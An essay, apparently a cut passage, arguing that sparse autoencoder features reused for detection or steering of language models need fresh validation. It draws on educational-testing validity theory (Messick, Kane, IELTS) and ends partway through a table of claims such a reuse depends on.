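# Validating interpretability features for uses beyond the purpose they were trained for

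## What sparse autoencoder features are and how they come to be reused

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into thousands or millions of units, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers look at what makes a feature active, give it a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", and use it to explain what the language model represents. Many then reuse the same feature to flag texts of a certain kind, or turn it up or down to change what the model writes.

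Evidence that a unit does one of these jobs well may be weak evidence that it does another well. Educational testing has a similar problem, and its rule is that anyone who uses a test for a new purpose or population must validate it again. Applying that rule to an SAE requires first looking at what its training rewards, which is narrower than the labels suggest.

### Activations and the residual stream

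A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Inside the model, each token has a long list of numbers, called its activations, which successive layers revise. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the residual stream as a direct path from input to output that every layer reads from and writes to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually sits at one point on that path.

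Information in the stream flows only forwards through the text. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's activations at the token "bar" are the same in both sentences, because the words that settle the meaning come later. A tool that reads only the activations at that token therefore can't tell the two meanings apart.

The numbers in the list mostly do not stand for one concept each, since single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Interpretability researchers usually explain this with two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model fits in more of these directions than the space has dimensions by making them nearly perpendicular. If both are right, researchers need to look for directions,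 and an SAE is one way to do so. The units it finds seem to differ from neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared a random subset of the units in one SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of those units, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

### The autoencoder and its loss

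Write x for the activations at one token, a vector of D numbers. The SAE has F units, called latents, and F is normally much larger than D. An encoder computes how active each latent i is:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a vector of learned weights, aᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from the active latents:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

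The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activity, and b is another learned constant. Training adjusts all these weights and constants to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over a very large number of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the latents' activity and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could halve zᵢ and double dᵢ, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some versions instead fix the decoder directions at length one, as *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does in its statement of the standard SAE. Others penalize the number of active latents, or keep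 the k largest and set the rest to zero.

For example, let x = (3, 1), with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), no constants, and λ = 2. Latents of (3, 1) reconstruct x perfectly but give a loss of 8, all of it from the penalty. Latents of (2, 1) leave an error of (1, 0) and give a loss of 1 + 6 = 7. The loss is lowest with latents of (2, 0), at 2 + 4 = 6. Minimising the loss therefore understates the strong component and drops the weak one. Templeton and colleagues call the understatement shrinkage and believe that it significantly harms SAEs in practice.

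Their own SAEs had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, many of which were dead, meaning they never fired on a large sample of text. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent was not captured by any latent.

The loss L does not measure whether a person can understand a latent or how changing one would affect what the language model writes. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction and sparsity are only a proxy for the interpretability they want. The proxy is a decent one, since they found that dictionaries (the full sets of latents of trained SAEs) with low loss tended to contain interpretable latents. But they also tried a different sparsity penalty, which improved their proxy metrics and made the latents less interpretable, for reasons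 they could not identify. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct everything perfectly by working as a lookup table, yet a reader would learn nothing from it about how the model represents anything.

Usefulness for control is at least as far from the SAE training objective as explanation is. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* that usefulness on downstream tasks is not a primary aim of SAE training. Explanation is the purpose people had in mind for SAEs, but the training loss does not measure it either, so it also needs its own evidence.

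### How a latent gets its label

A newly trained latent is just a number in a list, with no label. To find out what it responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent is most active. Templeton and colleagues show examples drawn from the top 20, and also sample passages from lower bands of activity. A person or a language model then proposes a description, which becomes the latent's label. The word "feature" is clearer when it refers to a latent together with its label, because the label may not match what the latent responds to. Many papers use the word for the latent alone.

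Labeling a latent carefully can take several tests, as one case from Templeton and colleagues shows. They noticed a latent that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it did not detect typos in general. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. They labeled it "errors in code", but added that they had not shown that it covers all such errors and suspected that many other latents cover different ones.

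Nobody can describe millions of latents by hand, so language models do it. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) describes the basic method, in which a researcher gives a language model some texts on which the latent is highly active and some on which it is not, and asks what the highly active ones share. The choice of texts affects the answer. A vague description may be enough to separate the top passages from random ones, while a very specific one may fit the top passages but miss those where the latent is moderately active.

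The automated interpretability score tests the result. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests, a language model acting as judge receives the label and a set of held-out passages, and predicts for each passage whether the latent fires anywhere in it. The score is the share of correct predictions:

score = (number of passages predicted correctly) / (number of passages)

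The test set for each latent holds 14 passages: 10 drawn at random, 2 from the latent's strongest activations, and 2 sampled with more weight on stronger activations. Most latents don't activate on most text, so a judge that ignored the label and always answered "does not fire" would typically get the 10 random passages right and score about 0.71. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured an average score of 0.839, or close to 12 of 14 correct, on an SAE with 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The labels clearly carry information, though less than a score of 0.839 might suggest.

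The score is also steady. Chanin found a standard deviation of only 0.004 over five runs with different random seeds, but a steady score can still be inaccurate. He could check the accuracy of several other SAE metrics on artificial activations built from known components, but not that of the interpretability score, because the judge needs real text to read and the artificial activations come with none.

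*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more precise version called fuzzing, in which the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether every marked token fits the label. If the label is about the tight end position in American football, "tight end" fits but "about" does not. Both versions test when a latent fires, without changing anything in the model.

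### Explanation, detection and control

A labelled latent can be used for explanation, detection or control. In explanation, people use a feature's activity to infer what the model represents. For example, if the "errors in code" feature is active, they infer that the model has registered a bug. In detection, they use the activity to flag an input or output, as when an operator wants to catch every request about making weapons. In control, they change the activity to change what the model does.

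Peng and colleagues divide these uses differently, by whether the concept is an input or an output. In detection and control, the concept is an input, because the user already knows what to catch or produce and looks for a latent that matches. When researchers use an SAE to find out which concepts a model represents, the concept is an output. They argue that SAEs are better suited to this second kind of task. The distinction matters partly because an SAE's dictionary is not guaranteed to be complete. A researcher who is exploring can work with whatever latents turn up, but an operator who needs a particular concept may find that no latent covers it.

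Detection and control also use different parts of the SAE. A detector runs the encoder on each token and combines the activations into one score for the passage, for instance by taking the largest. Steering, the usual means of control, uses the decoder direction, which has its own learned weights. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as the detecting part and the decoder as the generating part, and do not expect the encoder weights to be clean representations of a concept. A label based on top-activating passages primarily describes when the encoder fires. Someone who relies on that label for steering assumes that it also describes how the decoder direction affects the model's output.

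There are two common ways to steer. Clamping sets a latent to a chosen value c and leaves the others alone. Since the SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, replacing x by an edited reconstruction would also throw away everything the SAE had missed. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by keeping the reconstruction error and putting it back:

1. Compute the error, e = x − x̂.
2. Set zᵢ to c and decode again, which gives an edited reconstruction x̂′.
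3. Pass x′ = x̂′ + e on to the rest of the model.

Take x = (3, 1) again, with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), no constants, and latents of (2, 1). The reconstruction is (2, 1) and the error is (1, 0). Clamping the first latent to 5 changes the reconstruction to (5, 1), and restoring the error gives (6, 1). Without the third step the model would have received (5, 1), and part of the change would have been an accident of poor reconstruction. The whole procedure reduces to one line:

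x′ = x + (c − zᵢ) dᵢ

Additive steering skips the encoder and adds a fixed multiple of the decoder direction:

x′ = x + α m dᵢ

Here m is a reference level, often the latent's highest activity on a large sample of text, and α is the steering factor. Adding 3 times the first direction in the example also gives (6, 1), so the two methods agree on that token. They differ on tokens where the latent's activity is different. If it is 0, clamping to 5 adds 5 units, and if it is 7, clamping to 5 subtracts 2, while additive steering adds 3 in both cases. A result obtained with one method therefore may not hold for the other.

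### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

The best-known case of using a latent for control as well as explanation dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues found a latent, among the 34 million in their largest SAE, whose strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 passages that activated the latent fitted this label, on a scale from 0 to 3. Passages with strong activations fitted very well. Weaker activations also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. The latent also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text, and it was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

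This was good evidence of specificity, meaning that the bridge is present when the latent fires strongly. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had more difficulty rigorously measuring sensitivity, which is whether the latent fires whenever the bridge is present. The Wikipedia sentences were a basic check, which may be enough for explaining one latent, but a detector that has to catch every case would need much more.

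They also made clear that passages of text cannot establish causes, because a latent could respond reliably to something and still have no function in the model. To test for causal effects, they clamped the latent to ten times its highest observed activity, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They then clamped another latent, labelled "transit infrastructure", to five times its maximum and asked for the best way to a grocery store down the street, and the answer included a bridge. The labels came only from passages where the latents were active, while the interventions took place where they were inactive, so the labelling method did not guarantee that the two would agree.

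That same week Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours. According to its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommends driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend 10 dollars. Asked for a love story, it writes one about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" and cited its success in finding and altering such features as a reason to be more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work.

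The argument has some force, since that behaviour would be a strange coincidence if the label were wrong. But the intervention was well outside the conditions in which the label arose. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to clamp latents beyond the range seen in the SAE's training data to get interesting results. They suspect this was because they moved one latent alone, when related latents would normally be active with it. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model usually broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. The steering experiments also used only the dialogue format in which people use Claude, which was absent from the SAE's training data. The demonstration therefore applied the latent to a new purpose and a new population at once, and it succeeded impressively, though for only one vivid concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also lists as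 a possible failure that a feature's effects could differ from what its activations suggest, and reports no sign of this. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes up the same concern and asks whether a researcher could misunderstand a feature even when its label and steering effect correlate.

### Putting a number on control

A handful of striking replies cannot settle how well steering works in general. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark for the purpose, on which plain prompting beat SAE steering, and its scoring rule has since spread to other studies. For each of 500 concepts they sample 10 ordinary user instructions and let the steered model answer at 14 different strengths. They choose the best strength on half of the instructions and report results on the other half. A language model acting as judge rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three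 scales: whether the concept is present (C), whether the answer relates to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, which is the value the formula approaches as one rating approaches 0. An ordinary average would give ratings of 2, 0 and 2 a score of 1.33, rewarding a model that talks fluently about the bridge whatever the question.

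One of Wu and colleagues' sample answers scored near the middle of the scale. They asked the model to explain natural selection while steering it with an SAE feature for positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The model wrote that natural selection "was a resounding success" and thanked the participants for their enthusiasm. The judge gave the answer 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2.

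The instruction rating covers only topic, and the judge is told to ignore how informative the answer is, so a fluent, cheerful and entirely false account of natural selection could earn full marks. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the judge looks for the concept named in the feature's label. If the label is wrong, a feature that changes the output strongly and consistently will still score badly, so a low score could mean either that the feature gives poor control or that its label describes it poorly. Wu and colleagues accept that this affects their own results. Their labels came from an automatic pipeline that favours individual words and misses more abstract concepts, and they attribute part of the SAEs' weak performance to it.

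## What educational measurement requires when a test is put to a new use

Researchers label a latent from the passages on which it fires, and then often rely on the label for something else. Schools, employers and governments do much the same when they base a decision on a test score that its developers intended for a different one. Psychologists and education researchers have argued for about a century over what would justify this. To the extent that they agree, their answer is in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a rulebook that three American associations publish jointly. Two of them, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA), specialise in education, and the third is the American Psychological Association.

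The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. People therefore validate an interpretation for a particular use, not the test itself. The *Standards* calls the phrase "the validity of the test" incorrect on its own, because no test supports every interpretation in every situation.

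A college might use a mathematics test to place students in courses, a state might use it to award diplomas, and an admissions office might use it to choose applicants. The college assumes that a student will benefit from a particular course, the state that she has mastered a set curriculum, and the admissions office that she is likely to succeed at university work. There could be excellent evidence for one of these assumptions and none for the others, even though the score is the same.

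The 2014 edition was still the latest in September 2026, according to NCME's web page *Testing Standards*, but a revision is under way. AERA named the revision committee in June 2024, in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists an April session on revising the "Foundations" chapters, which include the one on validity. At another session that spring, AERA and NCME invited comments on proposed changes to the chapters about running tests.

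### Five sources of evidence

The associations list five sources of evidence. Not every use requires all five, but each claim behind a use needs support from a relevant source.

Evidence from test content comes from comparing the questions with the subject they should cover. For a licensing exam, experts might assign each question to a part of the occupation and look for gaps. Evidence from response processes concerns how people reach their answers. If a test is supposed to measure mathematical reasoning, someone has to check that candidates reason about the problem rather than just apply a memorised procedure. Evidence from internal structure concerns how the questions relate to one another. In a health survey, for example, researchers might check whether the questions on physical discomfort and those on emotional discomfort form two groups, as the theory behind the survey predicts. Evidence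 from relations to other variables includes the correlation between scores and later performance, and the weak correlations expected with things the test should not measure. The remaining source, the consequences of using the test, is the most disputed.

Correlations are easy to collect, but it is also easy to read too much into them. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, recalls that they were the standard way to judge a test from about 1920 to 1950. One psychologist wrote in 1946 that a test "is valid for anything with which it correlates". As a counterexample, Shepard describes an assembly-line study in which arm length correlated with packing speed because of the arbitrary distance at which the examiners had seated people from their materials. An employer who hired by arm length on that evidence would have been relying on an effect of the seating.

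A test can miss part of its construct, the concept it is meant to measure. Testers call this construct underrepresentation. An anxiety test that records only physical reactions, for instance, leaves out what people think and feel. Scores can also reflect something outside the construct, which testers call construct-irrelevant variance. Long word problems make a mathematics test partly a reading test, so students who are still learning English lose marks even when they can do the mathematics.

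Whether something counts as a flaw of either kind depends on the use. Suppose a state test covers a topic that some schools never teach. This is a strength when the test is used to compare achievement across states, since policymakers can see what schools neglect, but a defect when it is used to decide whether a student graduates, because the associations want such tests limited to what students have had a chance to learn. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, gives the example of mathematics problems about the weight of snow on a roof, which may engage a class in Colorado but would bias a comparison between Colorado and Florida.

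### Who has to supply the evidence

A test's developer must provide evidence for the uses they recommend and should warn against likely uses that lack support. Under Standard 1.4, anyone who interprets a score for some use in a way that nobody has validated must justify the new interpretation themselves, with a rationale and, if necessary, new evidence.

The words "if necessary" leave room for judgement. Earlier studies may apply to the new situation, particularly if there are many of them, they cover similar situations, and their results agree once researchers allow for sampling error and similar artefacts. A small local study could then be less informative than the earlier ones. Local evidence matters more if the earlier studies are few or inconsistent, or if the new situation differs markedly from those they covered. The associations also accept that higher stakes may call for higher standards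 of evidence.

McLeod (2021), in *Investigating Test Purpose Pluralism and Test Retrofitting in High-Stakes Language Proficiency Testing*, reports that Glenn Fulcher, a specialist in language testing, thinks scores might generalise to a new setting but validation arguments do not. Fulcher and those who accept reusing evidence both expect a user to explain why the old evidence applies, but Fulcher is more doubtful that the explanation will succeed.

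American courts have imposed a similar burden. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black people, and the company had no evidence that scores were related to performance in those jobs. Shepard credits such cases with leading testing experts to rethink their definition of validity. The company needed to show that the test measured intelligence relevant to the work, not just that it measured intelligence.

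### Messick's single judgement

The first official standards, from 1954, divided validity into types, and by 1966 there were three. Content validity concerned how well a test covered its subject, criterion-related validity concerned how well its scores correlated with an outside measure, and construct validity concerned inferences about unseen traits such as anxiety. Testers tended to choose the type by the kind of test, reviewing the content of achievement tests and correlating employment test scores with an outside measure.

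Samuel Messick, a psychologist whose 1989 chapter on validity became the standard reference, treated validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the inferences people draw from scores and the actions they take. Content reviews and correlations both contribute to that judgement, but neither settles it alone. Because the judgement also covers actions, a college that sends low scorers to a remedial class needs evidence to support that placement as well as its interpretation of the scores.

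He organised all this in a table with two columns, for test interpretation and test use, and two rows, for evidence and consequences. He warned that the four cells were intertwined. Shepard, who shares most of his views, still considers the table a mistake because it encouraged readers to separate the things he wanted to unite.

The chapter was also hard to put into practice, because it ran to 100 dense pages and described a process that never ends. In her 1993 review, Shepard observed that practitioners took this as permission to stop with incomplete evidence. Test manuals mentioned a little of every kind of evidence without weighing any of it, and the psychologist Lee Cronbach complained that they would "rake together miscellaneous correlations".

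### Kane's chain of claims

*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) offers a way to decide which evidence to collect. Kane worried that testers told only that more evidence is better would collect whatever was easiest, and he compared them to a pilot who has lost his compass but reports that the plane is making excellent time. He proposed writing down the reasoning that leads from a score to a decision, then looking for evidence on the doubtful steps.

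He calls the written reasoning the interpretive argument, and the case for believing it the validity argument. In later work the interpretive argument became the interpretation/use argument, a name that makes clear that it covers decisions too. His running example is an algebra test that a college uses to send new students either to calculus or to a remedial algebra course. Its argument begins like this:

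1. Students need some skill in algebra to succeed in calculus.
2. The test measures the algebra that the calculus course requires, reliably and without much systematic error.
3. The cut-off score is right, so that students at or above it have enough algebra and students below it lack some.

These claims would show who is ready for calculus, but they do not justify the placement. The college also assumes that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra and that students who complete it then do better in calculus. It assumes that students above the cut-off would gain little from the remedial course, since otherwise everyone should take it, and that two courses are better than one flexible calculus course for everybody. Kane considers hidden assumptions like these especially troublesome because people rarely check an assumption they have not noticed.

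An interpretive argument, he writes, is "no stronger than its weakest links". Kane does not attach probabilities to the links, but doing so shows why the principle matters. Suppose that an argument needs three claims, and that the evidence makes them 90, 90 and 30 per cent likely, each given the ones before it. The chance that all three hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243

If further research makes the first two claims certain, the chance that all the claims hold rises only from 0.243 to 0.3. Raising the weak claim from 0.3 to 0.6 without changing the others doubles that chance from 0.243 to 0.486. Yet researchers often put more work into the strong claims because they already know how to test them.

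For the algebra test, Kane would spend little effort on proving that calculus requires algebra, because hardly anyone doubts it. The cut-off deserves more attention, and a useful study would check whether students above it generally succeed in calculus and students below it generally do not. Researchers can take some assumptions as given, because every study brings in assumptions of its own and checking them all would never end. For example, a psychologist who measures reaction times may need to check a particular timer, but doesn't have to re-establish the physics behind it.

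The claim that a score shows readiness for calculus also depends on the claim that it measures algebra, more than the reverse. If the test turns out to measure reading as much as algebra, conclusions about both algebra and readiness for calculus are weakened. If the calculus teacher covers the necessary algebra in class, the score no longer shows who is ready, but it can still be a good measure of algebra. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, makes the general point that rejecting a use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation it relies on, but a sound interpretation is not enough to validate a use. Kane adds that more ambitious claims tend to be more useful but need more support, so one honest response to limited evidence is to make a less ambitious claim.

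### Repurposing and the case of IELTS

Wendler and Powers (2009), in *What Does It Mean to Repurpose a Test?*, gave the reuse of tests a name. A person repurposes a test by giving it to people, or using it for purposes, that its developers did not have in mind. Either change is enough. Wendler and Powers work at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which has an obvious commercial interest in reusing its own questions. They argue that customers often cannot wait for a new test and that discarding good development work is wasteful. Their procedure, as McLeod summarises it, has four steps:

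1. Find the differences between the original use and the new one, and the gap that they leave in the evidence.
2. Make a credible case that the new test-takers will interact with the test as the original ones did.
3. Build a validity argument from what evidence is available soon, and plan how to collect the rest.
4. Deal promptly with any problem that threatens the argument.

Fulcher and his co-author Fred Davidson are less comfortable with the practice, and have described using a test for something other than its validated purpose as "sleight of hand". They distinguish an upgrade retrofit, which improves a test for its existing purpose, from a change retrofit, which gives it a new purpose or new users. Their eleven-step procedure has one step where a panel can decide that a new test would be better and another where it decides whether to go ahead at all. The ETS procedure has neither step,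 which is a real weakness because it assumes the reuse will happen. But when Fulcher and Davidson looked for documented change retrofits in 2009, they found none.

The International English Language Testing System (IELTS) is a prominent example of a test put to a new use without a new validation. Its developers designed it to show whether candidates were ready to study or train in English, but by the mid-1990s governments were using it to decide immigration applications. This changed both the test's purpose and the population taking it. Governments made the change, and the testing organisations followed.

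In the research on the IELTS website, McLeod found only one report on immigration, from 2003. It compared 379 people who had taken the test for immigration with 4,675 who had taken it for further study. The immigration candidates scored higher. The 188 of them who were given a questionnaire generally liked the test, though they wanted more time for reading and writing and would have preferred only Australian accents in the listening section.

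None of this bears much on the decision that the scores inform. A government that turns away people who score below a cutoff presumably believes that those above it will manage better at work or in daily life, by enough to justify the refusal. Testing that belief would mean following immigrants after they arrive, or at least comparing the language in the test with the language their lives require. Candidates' opinions are no substitute for that evidence. In a later survey of 430 people who had taken IELTS, many felt that it did not measure their proficiency but still called it fair overall. Mapping scores onto a national scale such as the Canadian Language Benchmarks, which the Canadian government required in 2010, doesn't help much either. The mapping can show what level of English a score represents, but not whether an immigrant needs that level.

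Repurposing can be done with more care. *Repurposing a Business Learning Outcomes Assessment to College Students* (Ling, 2013) examined an American business test that universities in other countries had begun to use. The questions grouped together in the same way for students outside the United States as for American students, and the scores were highly reliable, at 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence on internal structure and consistency. It suits this case fairly well because the population changed but the test was still used for much the same purpose, measuring what business students have learned. It would give little support to an employer who wanted to hire by the score. Kim and Chung (2019), in *Psychometric Evidence to Assess Expanded Test Use*, likewise argue that a new population needs its own evidence, however strong the original evidence is, including checks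 on whether individual questions work the same way in both groups.

### Predicting who does well and knowing who benefits

The associations give the example of a school district that tests children for kindergarten readiness and keeps out those with low scores. If higher scores predict better performance on important kindergarten tasks, the district can defend interpreting the scores as predictions of performance and claiming that screening produces a class that performs better. This evidence does not yet show that screening does the most good for the children, because those with low scores might gain more from going to kindergarten than from staying out.

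Write E(s) for how well a child with score s will be doing two years from now, on average, if she enters kindergarten now, and W(s) for how well she will be doing if she waits a year. The test predicts performance if E(s) rises with s. Waiting helps the children whom the district holds back only if

W(s) > E(s) for scores s below the cut-off

We can't infer W, how low scorers would do if they waited, from the prediction. Imagine that low scorers who enter now reach 50 on some later measure and high scorers reach 80, so the test separates the two groups very well. If low scorers who wait reach only 48, holding them back lowers their scores by 2 points, and the test's accuracy only helps the district find the children it will harm. If they reach 60, the same test with the same correlation helps the district find children who will gain 10 points by waiting.

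To tell these cases apart, the district needs to compare low scorers who waited with similar low scorers who did not. More data on children who entered on time would not help. Shepard reported in 1993 that such comparisons had shown no academic benefit and some emotional harm from an extra year before regular kindergarten. Schools continued to use readiness tests widely, partly because testers treated those studies as research on the effects of school programmes rather than as evidence about validity.

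This mistake can seriously harm children. In the early 1970s, California schools used IQ tests to place Black children in classes for pupils then labeled "educable mentally retarded". The district in *Larry P. v. Riles* claimed that children who scored below 75 could not benefit from regular classes. In 1972 a federal court issued an injunction against the practice, partly because of the racial disproportion in the placements and partly because of the harm of a dead-end curriculum. A National Research Council panel reasoned in 1982 that if the special classes did not help the children in them, no test could be valid for sending children there, not even a reading comprehension test, which might seem more relevant than an IQ test.

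The associations make the test's developer responsible for showing that the scores measure the readiness skills. The district is responsible for validating its own interpretation of those scores and for evaluating the policy of using them for admission.

### Whether use belongs to validity at all

Some theorists think this makes the word "validity" cover too much. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity without mentioning use. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view validity is a property of the test, much as a thermometer measures temperature whatever anyone does with the reading. Researchers should then study how the attribute produces the scores, and worry less about what else the scores correlate with. The definition is attractively simple, but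 Borsboom et al. acknowledge that under it, calling a test valid no longer implies that it is reliable, predicts well or is free of bias.

Shepard objects that scores have several causes. If intelligence and practice on similar questions both raise a score, she would want to dispute the test's validity, and she concludes that the definition works only if the attribute explains all the variation. That seems too strong, since neither of the two conditions requires the attribute to be the only cause. Her better point is that a test could count as valid even if coaching mattered a great deal, while parents or judges who heard it called valid would expect much more.

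In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek separates the question of what scores mean from the question of whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. He would call the first inquiry validation and the second justification. Strong evidence that a biology exam matches the biology curriculum does not by itself justify making the exam a condition of graduating, and evidence that the graduation rule keeps more students in school does not show that the exam matches the curriculum. He draws a comparison with medicine, where whether a raised PSA reading accurately indicates prostate cancer is a separate question from what follows from treating the cancer. For justification, he would use methods from the evaluation of public programmes, such as needs assessment and cost-benefit analysis.

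Shepard replies that nobody can study what test scores mean without knowing how they will be used. Cizek counts a comparison between a test and a curriculum as evidence about meaning. But if a state has just adopted new standards, the researcher has to choose which curriculum to compare the test with. The new one is right for measuring a district's progress towards the new standards, while the old one is right for awarding diplomas to students whose teachers taught the old material. This is a good argument against cleanly separating meaning from use, though much of Cizek's case still holds. Even after the researcher has chosen a curriculum, a match between it and the test does not show that the diploma rule is wise.

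Cizek and Shepard also disagree about whether anyone can make the integrated judgement of meaning and use that Messick asked for. Cizek says that nobody ever has. Shepard answers that Cizek is looking for a single publication when he should look for a programme of research, and she points to several, including the 1982 panel on special education. She concedes that complete examples are rare.

This reflects an older disagreement about facts and values. Borsboom and Wijsen (2016), in *Frankenstein's validity monster*, defend keeping politics and science apart. Shepard thinks the two are already mixed whenever someone names a construct, chooses a population or decides which group differences to remove from a test. The 2014 Standards take a middle position on consequences. Unequal hiring rates count against validity if they come from a flaw in the test, such as testing advanced reading for a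 job that needs only basic literacy. If the rates reflect real differences in skills the job requires, they do not make the interpretation invalid, though they may still be a reason not to use the test.

If a government wanted to reuse IELTS for immigration, Borsboom and colleagues would require evidence that English proficiency also causes the differences in scores among immigration candidates. If it does, they would consider the test valid, and a change of purpose alone could not alter that. The government would still have to defend its admissions policy, but they would not call that defense validation. Cizek would have the government establish what the scores mean for these candidates and stop if the evidence is poor. If the evidence is good, he would have it identify everyone affected and weigh the policy's benefits against its harms. Shepard and Kane would require a single argument from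 the score to the decision, including the claim that selecting people by score brings the benefits the government expects. The government could not call the use valid until it had support for the doubtful parts of that argument.

All of them agree that evidence about what test scores mean is not enough to justify using a test, which is the most important point for reuse. Cizek and Kane both consider such evidence necessary but insufficient. Cizek quotes Borsboom and Mellenbergh, who wrote in 2007 that validity "cannot by itself justify" decisions such as selection and placement. They still disagree, largely about what someone may claim after gathering only the evidence about meaning. Under the 2004 definition, someone could truthfully call IELTS valid with no evidence about its use for immigration. The wording in the Standards makes that harder, so anyone reusing a test has a good reason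 to prefer that wording.

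## Writing down the claims that a proposed reuse depends on

The *Standards* make anyone who reuses a test responsible for justifying the new use, and the same rule makes sense for features. Kane's method of writing out the argument can also be applied to features, but only after the user has specified the exact use.

### Stating the use

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant and learns that one latent in its model has the label "errors in code". An engineer proposes turning the latent off so that the assistant makes fewer mistakes. The plan leaves open which replies should improve and by how much. It also hides a serious doubt, because if the latent helps the model to avoid bugs, turning it off will make the code worse. A version that someone could test would specify seven things:

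- Model: the version that customers use on 1 December, with its usual instructions.
- Layer: the residual stream after layer 20.
- Latent: number 41,207 in one named SAE.
- Edit: set the latent to zero on every token the model writes, and restore the reconstruction error.
- Input population: all requests for a Python function over the next six months.
- Intended change: the share of functions that fail their tests falls from 20 per cent to 15 per cent or less.
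- Tolerated side effects: the share of requests that the assistant refuses or leaves unfinished rises by at most 1 percentage point.

For detection, the user writes down a rule for reading the latent instead of the edit, such as "flag the reply if the latent exceeds 4 on any token". The main side effect is false alarms. For explanation, the user writes down the conclusion that a reader will draw, such as "the model registered a bug in this function".

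The intended change has to be explicit because the same information can help one task and hurt another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the example of features that represent which language a text is in. One project removes them so that a search system matches texts by meaning across languages, while another strengthens them so that a model answers in a chosen language.

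The company should also decide in advance what result would make it drop the plan. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about the insides of neural networks, recommends that researchers name the metric, the threshold and the dataset before they collect evidence. Otherwise they can explain away any failure, for instance by supposing that a feature with no effect shares its function with other features.

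### The claims and what would defeat them

A reuse can depend on up to six claims. The probes in the table are simple classifiers that researchers train directly on a model's activations with labelled examples.

| Claim | Uses that need it | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent is live | Explanation, detection and ablation; additive steering needs it only for choosing a label and a strength | It fires on a reasonable number of inputs from the stated population | It almost never fires on a large sample of those inputs |
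| It covers the concept | Detection, ablation, and any explanation that takes inactivity to mean absence | It fires on most cases in an independently labelled sample; for explanation, a retrained SAE has a similar latent | It misses a whole class of cases, or other latents carry much of the concept |
| The label is right | Explanation and detection; control if the user chose the latent by its label | The label predicts activity on unseen text, including near misses | The latent fires as strongly on near misses, or a rival label predicts its activity better |
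| The edit causes the change | Control, and any explanation on which the model uses the concept | The output changes as predicted, and by more than under random edits of the same size | Nothing changes, the change goes the wrong way, or random edits do as much |
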